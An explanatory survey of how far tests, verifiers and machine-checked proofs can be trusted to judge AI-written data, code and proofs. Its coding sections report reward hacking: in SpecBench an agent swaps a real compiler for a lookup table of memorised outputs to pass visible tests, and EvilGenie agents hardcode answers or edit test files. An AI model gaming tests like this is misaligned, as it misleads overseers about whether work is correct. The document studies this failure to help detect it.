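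The strong verifier was trained on all 60,000 real images, so filtering gave the generator indirect access to data it had never seen. When Yi and colleagues trained the generator on all 60,000 images at the start, filtering still prevented collapse but no longer improved the FID. To get an improvement, a developer who already trains on all the available data would need a verifier with another source of knowledge.

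A second measure, based on how well the generator accounts for real images it has not seen, did show the predicted reversal. Lower is again better. In runs of 50 rounds, it improved until roughly round 10 to 15, then worsened and ended at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The FID kept improving over those later rounds. The verifier favoured sharp, realistic digits and rejected too many of the types that were hard to generate, so the images looked better but became less varied.

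### When a stricter filter makes the model worse

Yi and colleagues find that a verifier's strictness affects how fast the model converges but not what it converges to. Sheen and Zhou examine strictness on its own, using an unbiased verifier that accepts a generated answer if it differs from the true value by at most a tolerance δ.

Sheen and Zhou also study a linear model. The initial model estimates d coefficients from n real examples, so its predictions are off by about √(d/n) when the noise in the real data has a standard deviation of 1. It then generates m new answers by adding random noise of standard deviation σ̃ to its predictions. They compare this noise to the sampling temperature of a language model, which controls how much its answers vary.

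One cost of strictness is that fewer examples survive. When δ is small, the accepted share is roughly proportional to

δ / √(σ̃² + d/n)

With a model of 20 coefficients, 2,000 real examples and generation noise of 0.3, a tolerance of 0.03 leaves about 76 of 1,000 generated answers for training. Halving the tolerance to 0.015 leaves about 38. Generating more answers makes up for the loss but takes more computation.

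The verifier's strictness also affects which questions remain in the data. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, the model's prediction is 7, and the tolerance is 1. Without noise, the model answers 7 every time and the verifier always rejects it, so the model learns nothing about this question, and the accepted data contain only questions it already got right. If the model adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, about 16% of its answers fall between 9 and 11, and training on those can correct its prediction.

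Some randomness in the generated answers therefore helps. When the whole model is retrained on enough accepted examples and the tolerance is below the noise level, the squared error inherited from the initial model shrinks in proportion to (δ/σ̃)⁴, so halving the tolerance cuts this part of the error by a factor of about 16. But too much noise puts most answers outside the tolerance and leaves little to train on, so an intermediate noise level works best.

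The results differ under partial fine-tuning, in which developers update only some of a model's parameters, often to save computation. Suppose training updates s of the d coefficients and freezes the rest, errors included. When the generation noise is larger than the model's initial error and the tolerance is smaller than it, the variance that this training adds is roughly

sσ̃δ/m + sσ̃(d − s)/(mnδ)

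The first term comes from the noise left in the accepted answers, and it falls as the tolerance δ shrinks. The second comes from errors in the frozen coefficients, which act as extra noise when the model fits the other coefficients. A stricter check does not remove this noise and leaves fewer examples to average it over, so the second term grows as δ shrinks.

The two terms are equal when δ is √((d − s)/n). With 10 of 20 coefficients frozen and 2,000 real examples, δ is about 0.07. Tightening the tolerance below this level raises the total, even though every accepted answer is more accurate. Retraining all the coefficients removes the second term. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it is a better guide to the shape of the trade-off than to the exact best tolerance.

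Because this verifier is centred on the truth, repeated rounds do not produce the reversal in Yi and colleagues' model. If the tolerance is small compared with the noise, and each round supplies enough accepted examples, retraining the whole model shrinks the initial error geometrically until only sampling error remains. A loose tolerance makes progress very slow, because the number of rounds needed to reduce the initial error by a fixed proportion grows at least as fast as the square of the ratio of tolerance to noise, (δ/σ̃)². A tolerance ten times the noise level can therefore require on the order of a hundred rounds.

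Sheen and Zhou tested these predictions on a real task, estimating how people would rate the similarity of two sentences on a scale from 0 to 5. They trained a linear model with 762 coefficients on numerical features from a small language model, which they kept fixed. The verifier accepted a generated score if it was close enough to the human one. Test error was lowest at an intermediate tolerance and an intermediate noise level.

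This was true even when Sheen and Zhou retrained all the coefficients, where the theory does not predict that tightening will backfire in this way. They suggest that noise in the human scores may have affected the result. A further experiment suggests that a shortage of examples was another cause. When they generated enough answers to train on the same number of accepted examples at every setting, a tight tolerance gave the lowest error.

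### Tests on language models

Yi and colleagues ran their loop on SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter language model. They first trained it to summarise news articles using 12.5% of a standard dataset. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarised the training articles, and the researchers retrained it on the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Its score on unseen articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. Without filtering, the score fluctuated around its starting point.

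The rise and plateau fit the theory, but the experiment could not test the predicted reversal because the verifier had no bias by the measure the researchers used to evaluate the model. Both the verifier and the evaluation scored summaries by their word overlap with the human ones. The unfiltered model did not collapse within 15 rounds, which fits the view that collapse can be mild in realistic training. The closest evidence on biased checkers and language models is Egashira and colleagues' work on reinforcement learning, in which models learned the faults of their arithmetic checkers.

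The linear theory also assumes one correct set of coefficients, so a single distance can measure how wrong a model is. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a complex domain such as language may have no single true model. A summary can be accurate but dull, for example, and a checker may improve one quality at the expense of another, as happened with the digits. The direction of the effects may well carry over to large language models, but there is no basis for applying the formulas' numerical thresholds to them.

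A large model can also be a poor checker for reasons that have little to do with its general ability. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 12.5% of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They compared several ways of choosing which of the generated summaries to train on. Training on the 12.5% closest to the professional summaries produced a better model than training on all the professional summaries. This saves no human labour, because the selection relied on a professional summary of every article.

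The other methods did not use the professional summaries. In one, Llama-3, a newer model that wrote better summaries, selected the Llama-2 summaries it rated most probable, and training on them worked about as well as training on a random selection. Training on Llama-2's own selection worked better, and the resulting model outperformed the original generator. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 selected examples that were easier to learn from, and that Llama-3's ratings were less closely related to the quality of Llama-2's text. They adapted p* to graded scores and used the professional summaries to calculate it for each method. p* ranked Llama-2 above Llama-3 as a selector, and developers can calculate it before they train anything.

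## How much does passing the tests say about AI-written code?

Most of what researchers know about the reliability of tests comes from benchmarks, which are sets of automatically scored programming tasks. A model's score is usually the share of tasks its code passes the tests for. This score is easy to misread because tests reject some correct code and pass some code that developers would not accept.

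### How a benchmark grades a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with an issue (a bug report or feature request) that the project's developers later resolved. An agent receives the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code.

Two sets of tests then grade the patch. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set checks whether the patch has broken something else, so its tests pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards. The agent sees neither set, and its patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

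The developers who fixed the issue wrote these tests to check their own solution, and the benchmark uses them to judge everyone else's. A test can therefore be too strict. One task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, and asks for diagrams that show the types declared in a program. The hidden tests for it include this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
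```

The developers had put part of their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. The tests import this function, so if a correct patch organises the code differently, the import fails and the tests never run.

A test can also be too weak. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites, that changes how the function `escape()` encodes special characters. In simplified form, the test is:

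```python
assert escape("it's") == "it&#x27;s"
```

A second function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in a text into links and has to handle the encoded characters correctly. A complete fix has to account for `urlize()`, but the test never calls it, so a patch that repairs only `escape()` passes.

Finally, a test can be at odds with the instructions. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` that finds a number whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. The issue given to the agent says only that the function misses the root 0. The developers' pull request fixed two other issues as well and extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The tests cover all of this, roughly as follows (`True` asks for every root):

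```python
assert nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17) == 0             # described in the issue
assert nthroot_mod(1, 3, 14, True) == [1, 9, 11]  # not mentioned anywhere
```

An agent that does exactly what the issue asks will fail the second line.

### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI tried to remove such faults in 2024. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that were kept became SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, only six points higher than six months before, and it was unclear whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

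OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems: 35.5% had tests that enforced one particular implementation, 18.8% had tests of behaviour that the description did not mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

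The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had failed to solve. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark, but the 362 unaudited problems may also have faults. In particular, the audit was unlikely to find weak tests, because a model seldom fails a task whose tests are too easy to pass.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the instructions did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in a later version. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for at least some tasks. An overly strict test makes this problem worse, since reproducing the developers' solution from training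 may be the only practical way to pass it.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. According to *SWE-Bench Pro*, the paper that introduced it, a professional engineer reviewed every problem, clarified its description and removed ambiguous tests. Within eight months, the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

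OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, this time of all 731 tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of those 286 followed:

- AI agents investigated each task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run the tests. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken.
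- Five software engineers examined each task and formed a judgement before they consulted the automated analysis. This review judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken.

The reviews differed most over weak tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts omit any faults the filter missed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

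If 30% of tasks are broken, as that estimate suggests, the model with the best pass rate, 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have weak tests and are easy to pass. On the others, the model must have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state. High scores therefore need as much scrutiny as low ones, even on a benchmark that experts have screened.

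### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

Even repaired tests would miss much of what developers look for. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project, also care whether code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated features unchanged. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Bavota, 2026) lists 87 types of quality problem, many of which are not functional bugs, based on corrections to AI-written code, developers' conversations with AI tools and 20 interviews.

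In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. It recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 AI-written pull requests for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The tasks covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and the models' pass rates on them were close to their rates on the whole benchmark.

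The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and either accepted it or requested changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written it. METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual checks on such old code. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches because nobody had instructed the agents to write tests.

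To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of them as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches that maintainers disagree about. To adjust for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, if the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

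After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR summarises this as roughly half of the test-passing patches being unfit to merge. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, though the pytest figure depends on a single maintainer.

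METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. Others broke code elsewhere in the project, and some did not fix the issue, even though they passed the tests meant to check that. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its test-passing patches to be functionally wrong. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

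The gap matters for forecasts of what AI can do. METR often expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. The exact values are uncertain because few SWE-bench tasks take a person very long. METR also found signs that maintainer acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

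METR acknowledges several limits to the study. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The study used a single benchmark and one way of running the agents. Maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches because these were already part of their projects. The main analysis assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. A check of 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, found valid work on only one issue, but METR had not chosen the patches at random.

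An earlier comparison by METR (2025) had a similar result on 18 much larger tasks, but its reviewers were METR's own staff. The newest model in the 2026 study is Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, includes no repeat with later models through mid-November 2026.

The closest thing to a follow-up comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks that maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote for their own code, along with their conditions for merging a patch. A patch that fails any essential condition scores zero, and other patches are scored on how many of the remaining conditions they meet. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists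 the versions separately. The June scores show that newer models still fell well short of maintainers' standards, but not whether the gap METR found has narrowed, because the tasks are different and Cognition selected them to be hard.

One FrontierCode task shows why no test of behaviour can catch some of these faults. The task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and print all the program's warnings through it. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error output. The program prints the same text as it would if every line went through the function. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

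Reviewers' taste could explain part of METR's result. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes personal taste from the grading by using tests to check objective requirements taken from real code reviews. It has 303 repair tasks built around these requirements. In one task, a program must raise an error when it meets an unsupported type of data, and the error message must name that type. One test checks for the error and another for the name. Across four models, 644 patches passed the functional tests, but 221 of those (34%) broke the additional requirement, even though the instructions stated it. The 34% may not carry over to ordinary work, because models helped to build the tasks and deliberately introduced the bugs.

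### When the agent works towards the tests

SWE-bench hides its tests until the agent has finished. In everyday use, an agent can usually run the tests as often as it likes and keep changing the code until they pass, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct. If each wrong attempt has a 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 50 independent wrong attempts passes is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, because the agent reads the error messages and adapts its code to them, which can raise the chance further. Training a model on test results can also make its wrong code more likely to pass, as happened with the faulty arithmetic checkers.

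Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far apart passing the tests and doing the task can be. They wrote 30 tasks that range from a small program for reading data files to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each one, the agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which exercise one feature at a time. A second set, which the agent never sees, combines the same features as a real user would. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

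Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

The most extreme case was a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

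Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the run kept whichever version had the higher visible score, so it discarded the compiler in favour of the table.

Such deliberate cheating was rare. More often, the agent built features that worked only when used separately. One database program used separate code for joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the grouping code could not find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden test results "reward hacking", meaning the exploitation of a flawed measure of success, but much of it looks like ordinary incomplete engineering that the visible tests were too narrow to detect.

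The difference grew with the size of the job. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, though, and some large programs split easily into independent parts. The difference was smaller for stronger models, but no model eliminated it. More time did not reliably help either. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a full model with it. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 percentage points at the 10th step to 57.8 at the 100th.

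Human supervision does not remove the problem if the people rely on the same tests. Zhao and colleagues also examined a compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision. It passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs, yet it passed only 83.3% of the hidden tests, compared with 97.8% of the visible ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should refuse, such as this one, which tries to leave a loop when there is no loop:

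```c
int main() { break; return 0; }
```

The well-known suite contained only valid programs, so nothing in it would have revealed that the compiler accepted invalid ones.

### Stronger tests

Property-based testing removes the need to choose each input and work out its expected result. The developer states a property that must hold for every input, and a tool generates hundreds of inputs in search of one that violates it. The two-clause specification for sorting becomes:

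```python
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = my_sort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The two `assert` lines correspond to its two clauses. A lookup table of memorised answers would fail almost at once, because the inputs change from run to run. Without the last line, the function that always returns an empty list would pass again. Random inputs also miss rare faults. If a function fails for only one of the 4.3 billion possible 32-bit integers, a million random values have about a 0.02% chance of including it.

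Fuzzing runs a program on very large numbers of random or altered inputs, often malformed ones. Many fuzzing tools record which parts of the code each input reaches and build further inputs from those that reached new parts, so they find rare paths much faster than purely random testing. The simplest version looks only for crashes, which reveals little about whether the output is right. Comparing the output with that of a trusted program is more informative. Liu and colleagues did this for HumanEval, automatically altering existing inputs and comparing the results with those of a reference solution. With about 80 times as many tests, the models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. Feeding malformed programs to both Claude's compiler and an established one would have exposed the missing error messages. This method requires a trusted program for comparison, which may not exist for new software.

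Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes small deliberate errors in working code, such as changing `age >= 18` to `age > 18`, and runs the tests on each altered version. If the tests use only the ages 10 and 30, both versions pass, and the developer learns that a test for 18 is missing. The share of altered versions that the tests catch indicates how thorough the tests are, although some alterations don't change the code's behaviour, so no test could catch them.

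Small edits of this kind are unlike the mistakes of a capable model, which more often leaves out part of a fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) therefore has a model write plausible but wrong patches that pass a benchmark's existing tests, then generates tests that reject them. It also generates tests for code that the fix affects but the original tests never run. Django's `urlize()` shows why both steps are useful.

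Adding tests can expose many wrong patches where the original tests were weak. *UTBoost* (2025) generated extra tests for SWE-bench and identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were insufficient. Agents had submitted 584 patches that passed the original tests for those tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 (15.7%) were wrong. In SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection, 170 of 599 such patches (28.4%) on 23 tasks were wrong. These rates apply only to the tasks with weak tests, which make up about 5% of SWE-bench Verified.

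Adding tests can also cause more correct code to be rejected, especially if a model derives the tests from one reference solution and copies its incidental details. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) addresses this by grading a test suite on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same issue, so a suite that merely rejects more code does not score higher. Lu and colleagues had the writers of each FrontierCode task do something similar by hand. A writer first tried to pass the checks with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution unlike the original to see whether the checks would reject it. Lu and colleagues also run the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail, because a test that passes both before and after a fix is no evidence that the fix works.

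Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, exposed the false compiler in *SpecBench*. Showing the agent more tests was a less dependable remedy. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined several features, the difference for the database task fell from 35 points to 9, because the agent now had a reason to make the parts work together. But the difference grew by 25 points for the compiler task and hardly changed for several others.

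Held-out tests seem to help less on small problems. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents short programming exercises and made it easy to cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code or editing the test files. Held-out tests were only slightly better at detecting cheating, while a model judge that read the code was highly effective in clear cases. Held-out tests are probably more valuable for large systems, where parts of the code can fail in combinations that the visible tests don't cover.

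Hidden tests also become less informative with use. Each time a developer asks the agent to fix a hidden test failure, that test becomes another target. Choosing among many versions by their hidden test scores has a similar effect, even if the agent never sees the tests. A team that wants an unbiased final measurement has to keep some tests out of the whole process until the end.

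## When can a machine-checked proof replace testing?

Even a large test suite runs a program on only some of its possible inputs. A function that sorts ten 32-bit integers, for example, has about 10^96 of them. A proof can cover them all because it applies to any arbitrary list, not just particular ones. A proof can therefore replace testing for the property it establishes, but someone still has to choose that property.

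### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems also write mathematical theorems and proofs. Every Lean proof breaks down into small steps that follow fixed rules of logic. Take the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if there is a whole number k such that n = 2k + 1. To prove the theorem, one has to find a number that plays the role of k for n². The number 2k² + 2k works, because

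(2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1

The checker only has to confirm that the two sides are equal, whether 2k² + 2k came from a mathematician, a language model or a lucky guess.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) explains that every proof in Lean must pass a check by a small program called the kernel. If the kernel is correct, mistakes elsewhere in Lean can't let a false theorem through. *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson 2026) traces the idea back half a century to the computer scientist Robin Milner, who designed a language in which programs could create theorems only by applying a protected set of inference rules.

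The programming language Dafny and the Rust verification tool Verus rely on more automation. The programmer gives each function preconditions, which must hold when the function starts, and postconditions, which must hold when it returns. The tool turns these and the code into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that would make a formula false. The tool accepts the code if the solver shows that no such values exist, but rejects it if the solver runs out of time, even if the code is correct.

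The solver saves a lot of work, but it is a large program that users have to trust, and its proofs can be fragile. Minor edits to a program could break proofs made with Z3, a leading solver, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Z3's creator, Leonardo de Moura, started Lean in 2013 to combine automated proof with proofs that people build interactively.

Kernels can have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel and also passed nanoda, an independent checker. Paulson knows of no case of a second checker catching an error that a kernel missed, and doubts that storing proofs for rechecking is worth the memory. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, replies that the false proof needed a different bug in each program, and that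 nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported the kernel's. Lean's developers had a fix for the kernel within an hour of that report.

By October, Lean included a checker called con-leche that Claude had written and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), this proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but users must still trust the compiler that builds it and the set theory that the proof assumes. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly asked to.

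### Sorting with a proof

GenProg's trick of returning an empty list works as well against a proof as it did against tests. This Dafny program asks only for ordered output:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition. It requires that, for any two positions in the output, the earlier value is no larger than the later one. An empty list has no positions, so it cannot violate the condition, and Dafny accepts the program for every possible input.

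A second postcondition closes the gap:

```dafny
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

A multiset records which values a list contains and how often each occurs, so the output now has to be a rearrangement of the input. Dafny rejects the empty list, since an input of [3] requires an output that contains a 3. A program that does the job can start with an empty list and insert the numbers one at a time, each in its proper place:

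```dafny
predicate Sorted(s: seq<int>) {
  forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |s| ==> s[i] <= s[j]
}

method Insert(x: int, s: seq<int>) returns (t: seq<int>)
  requires Sorted(s)
  ensures Sorted(t)
  ensures multiset(t) == multiset(s) + multiset{x}
// body omitted

method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures Sorted(ys)
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
{
  ys := [];
  for n := 0 to |xs|
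    invariant Sorted(ys)
    invariant multiset(ys) == multiset(xs[..n])
  {
    assert xs[..n+1] == xs[..n] + [xs[n]];
    ys := Insert(xs[n], ys);
  }
  assert xs[..|xs|] == xs;
}
```

The proof depends on the two `invariant` lines, which state that after the loop has processed n numbers, the output is in order and contains exactly the first n values of the input. Dafny checks that this is true at the start, when both lists are empty, and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. It is therefore true at the end, when n is the length of the whole list, which gives the two postconditions. The `assert` lines are hints that state facts about lists that are obvious to a person but that the solver may not find unaided.

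Someone who wants to know what this program does has to read the two postconditions of `Sort` and the definition of `Sorted`, but can skip the loop, the invariants and the hints because Dafny has checked them. If the author had mistyped `s[i] <= s[j]` as `s[i] <= s[i]`, every list would count as sorted, and a function that returned its input unchanged would pass. With a proof, the reader therefore has to check the specification instead of the code. This saves work when the specification is much shorter than the code, as it is for an elaborate sorting algorithm, but a specification can also be as long and intricate as the program.

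### How often AI can write the proof

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) was the largest test at the time of whether language models can write code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. Most tasks ask for a single function, and typical solutions are under 100 lines. Each of the nine models usually had five attempts at a task and saw the proof checker's error messages after each failure.

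| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications collected | 3,029 | 2,334 | 7,141 |
| Left after quality checks | 2,334 | 2,166 | 6,368 |
| Solved by the best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Solved by at least one model | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The Lean success rates leave out 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, which the researchers scored separately. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in Dafny, and GPT-5 did best in the other two languages.

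Part of the difference between languages comes from what a proof has to cover. Dafny's integers have no maximum size, but Verus uses the machine's integers, which do. Adding two large positive numbers can exceed that maximum, so a Verus proof has to show that this never happens. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worst in Lean mainly because they had been trained on Lean mathematics rather than Lean programs.

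The models could not change the specifications, and a script rejected known ways to switch off the checker, such as Lean's keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. The researchers inspected a random sample of the successes. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated poorly from another language. The models sometimes gave trivial solutions when a weak specification allowed them.

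Completing a proof for existing code is easier than writing both the code and the proof. On DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with their hints and invariants removed, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025, and at least one model solved about 96%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes this as progress in localized proof repair.

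Later results suggest that proofs are also becoming easier to obtain for larger programs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) contains 849 tasks from nine Rust verification projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 94% of them at an average cost of $13.70 and 15 minutes per task, while GPT-5 solved 50% in the same kind of agent. On a set of 460 tasks without supplied lemmas (intermediate results that the main proof relies on), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 87%, but the average cost rose to $52.

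VeriContest, published in May 2026, is a benchmark of 946 competition problems in Rust. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of the problems, but when given both the code and the specification, it produced an acceptable proof for only 13.95%. That gap was short-lived. By October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) had presented a solution to the benchmark, as its title indicates.

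All these benchmarks supply the specification when they test proofs. *VerifyThisBench* (2025) required models to write the specification, code and proof together, and the results were generally poor. Newer models would surely do better, but a higher score would be hard to interpret because the benchmark relied on the model's own judgement of whether its specification matched the task. As with SciWalker's tests, a single misunderstanding can affect everything the model writes.

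### Why parts that verify alone can fail together

When Dafny checks `Sort`, it uses only the conditions that `Insert` declares, not the code inside `Insert`. Suppose the author had left out the last of these conditions, that the result contains the old values plus the new one. `Insert` would still verify, since there would be less to prove. But `Sort` would fail, because the remaining conditions would allow `Insert` to return an empty list. Dafny would therefore reject the program even though it would run correctly on every input.

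Preconditions cause the opposite problem. `Insert` requires a list that is already in order. If another part of the program calls it with an unordered list, `Insert` is still correct, but the proof of the caller fails. In a large program, whoever writes a function has to anticipate which facts its callers will need and which conditions they can meet. A model that works on one function at a time may not have the information to predict either.

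Hiding the inside of each part also lets a developer replace `Insert` with a faster version without rechecking `Sort`, provided the declared conditions stay the same. Bursuc and colleagues explain that Lean treats theorems similarly, letting one theorem use what another states but not the details of its proof.

If a condition is missing, Dafny rejects the program, which delays the work but lets no error through. Informal descriptions don't have this protection. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) describes a system in which a language model summarises functions in ordinary language and uses the summaries to look for memory errors in the whole program. If a summary omits a condition, later reasoning can amplify the mistake. On one set of 1,711 programs, working from summaries reduced wrong verdicts from 153 to 96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but increased them from 107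 to 168 for the smaller Qwen3.5-27B.

### What mathematicians still had to inspect

Mathematicians have the most experience with machine-checked AI work, partly because the requirements in mathematics are already close to formal statements. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

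About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. Lean's kernel would not have accepted a step with the wrong sign. But the post also explains why including Lean code doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct.

The first thing to check is what the code states. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If the code required positive numbers but also included the condition c < a by accident, the statement would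 be trivially true, since aⁿ alone would be larger than cⁿ. Lean would accept a short proof of it, just as Dafny accepted the empty list.

Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, and for around 38 of them the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. Xena has no reason to think that the code would fail a closer inspection, but at the time nobody had done one systematically.

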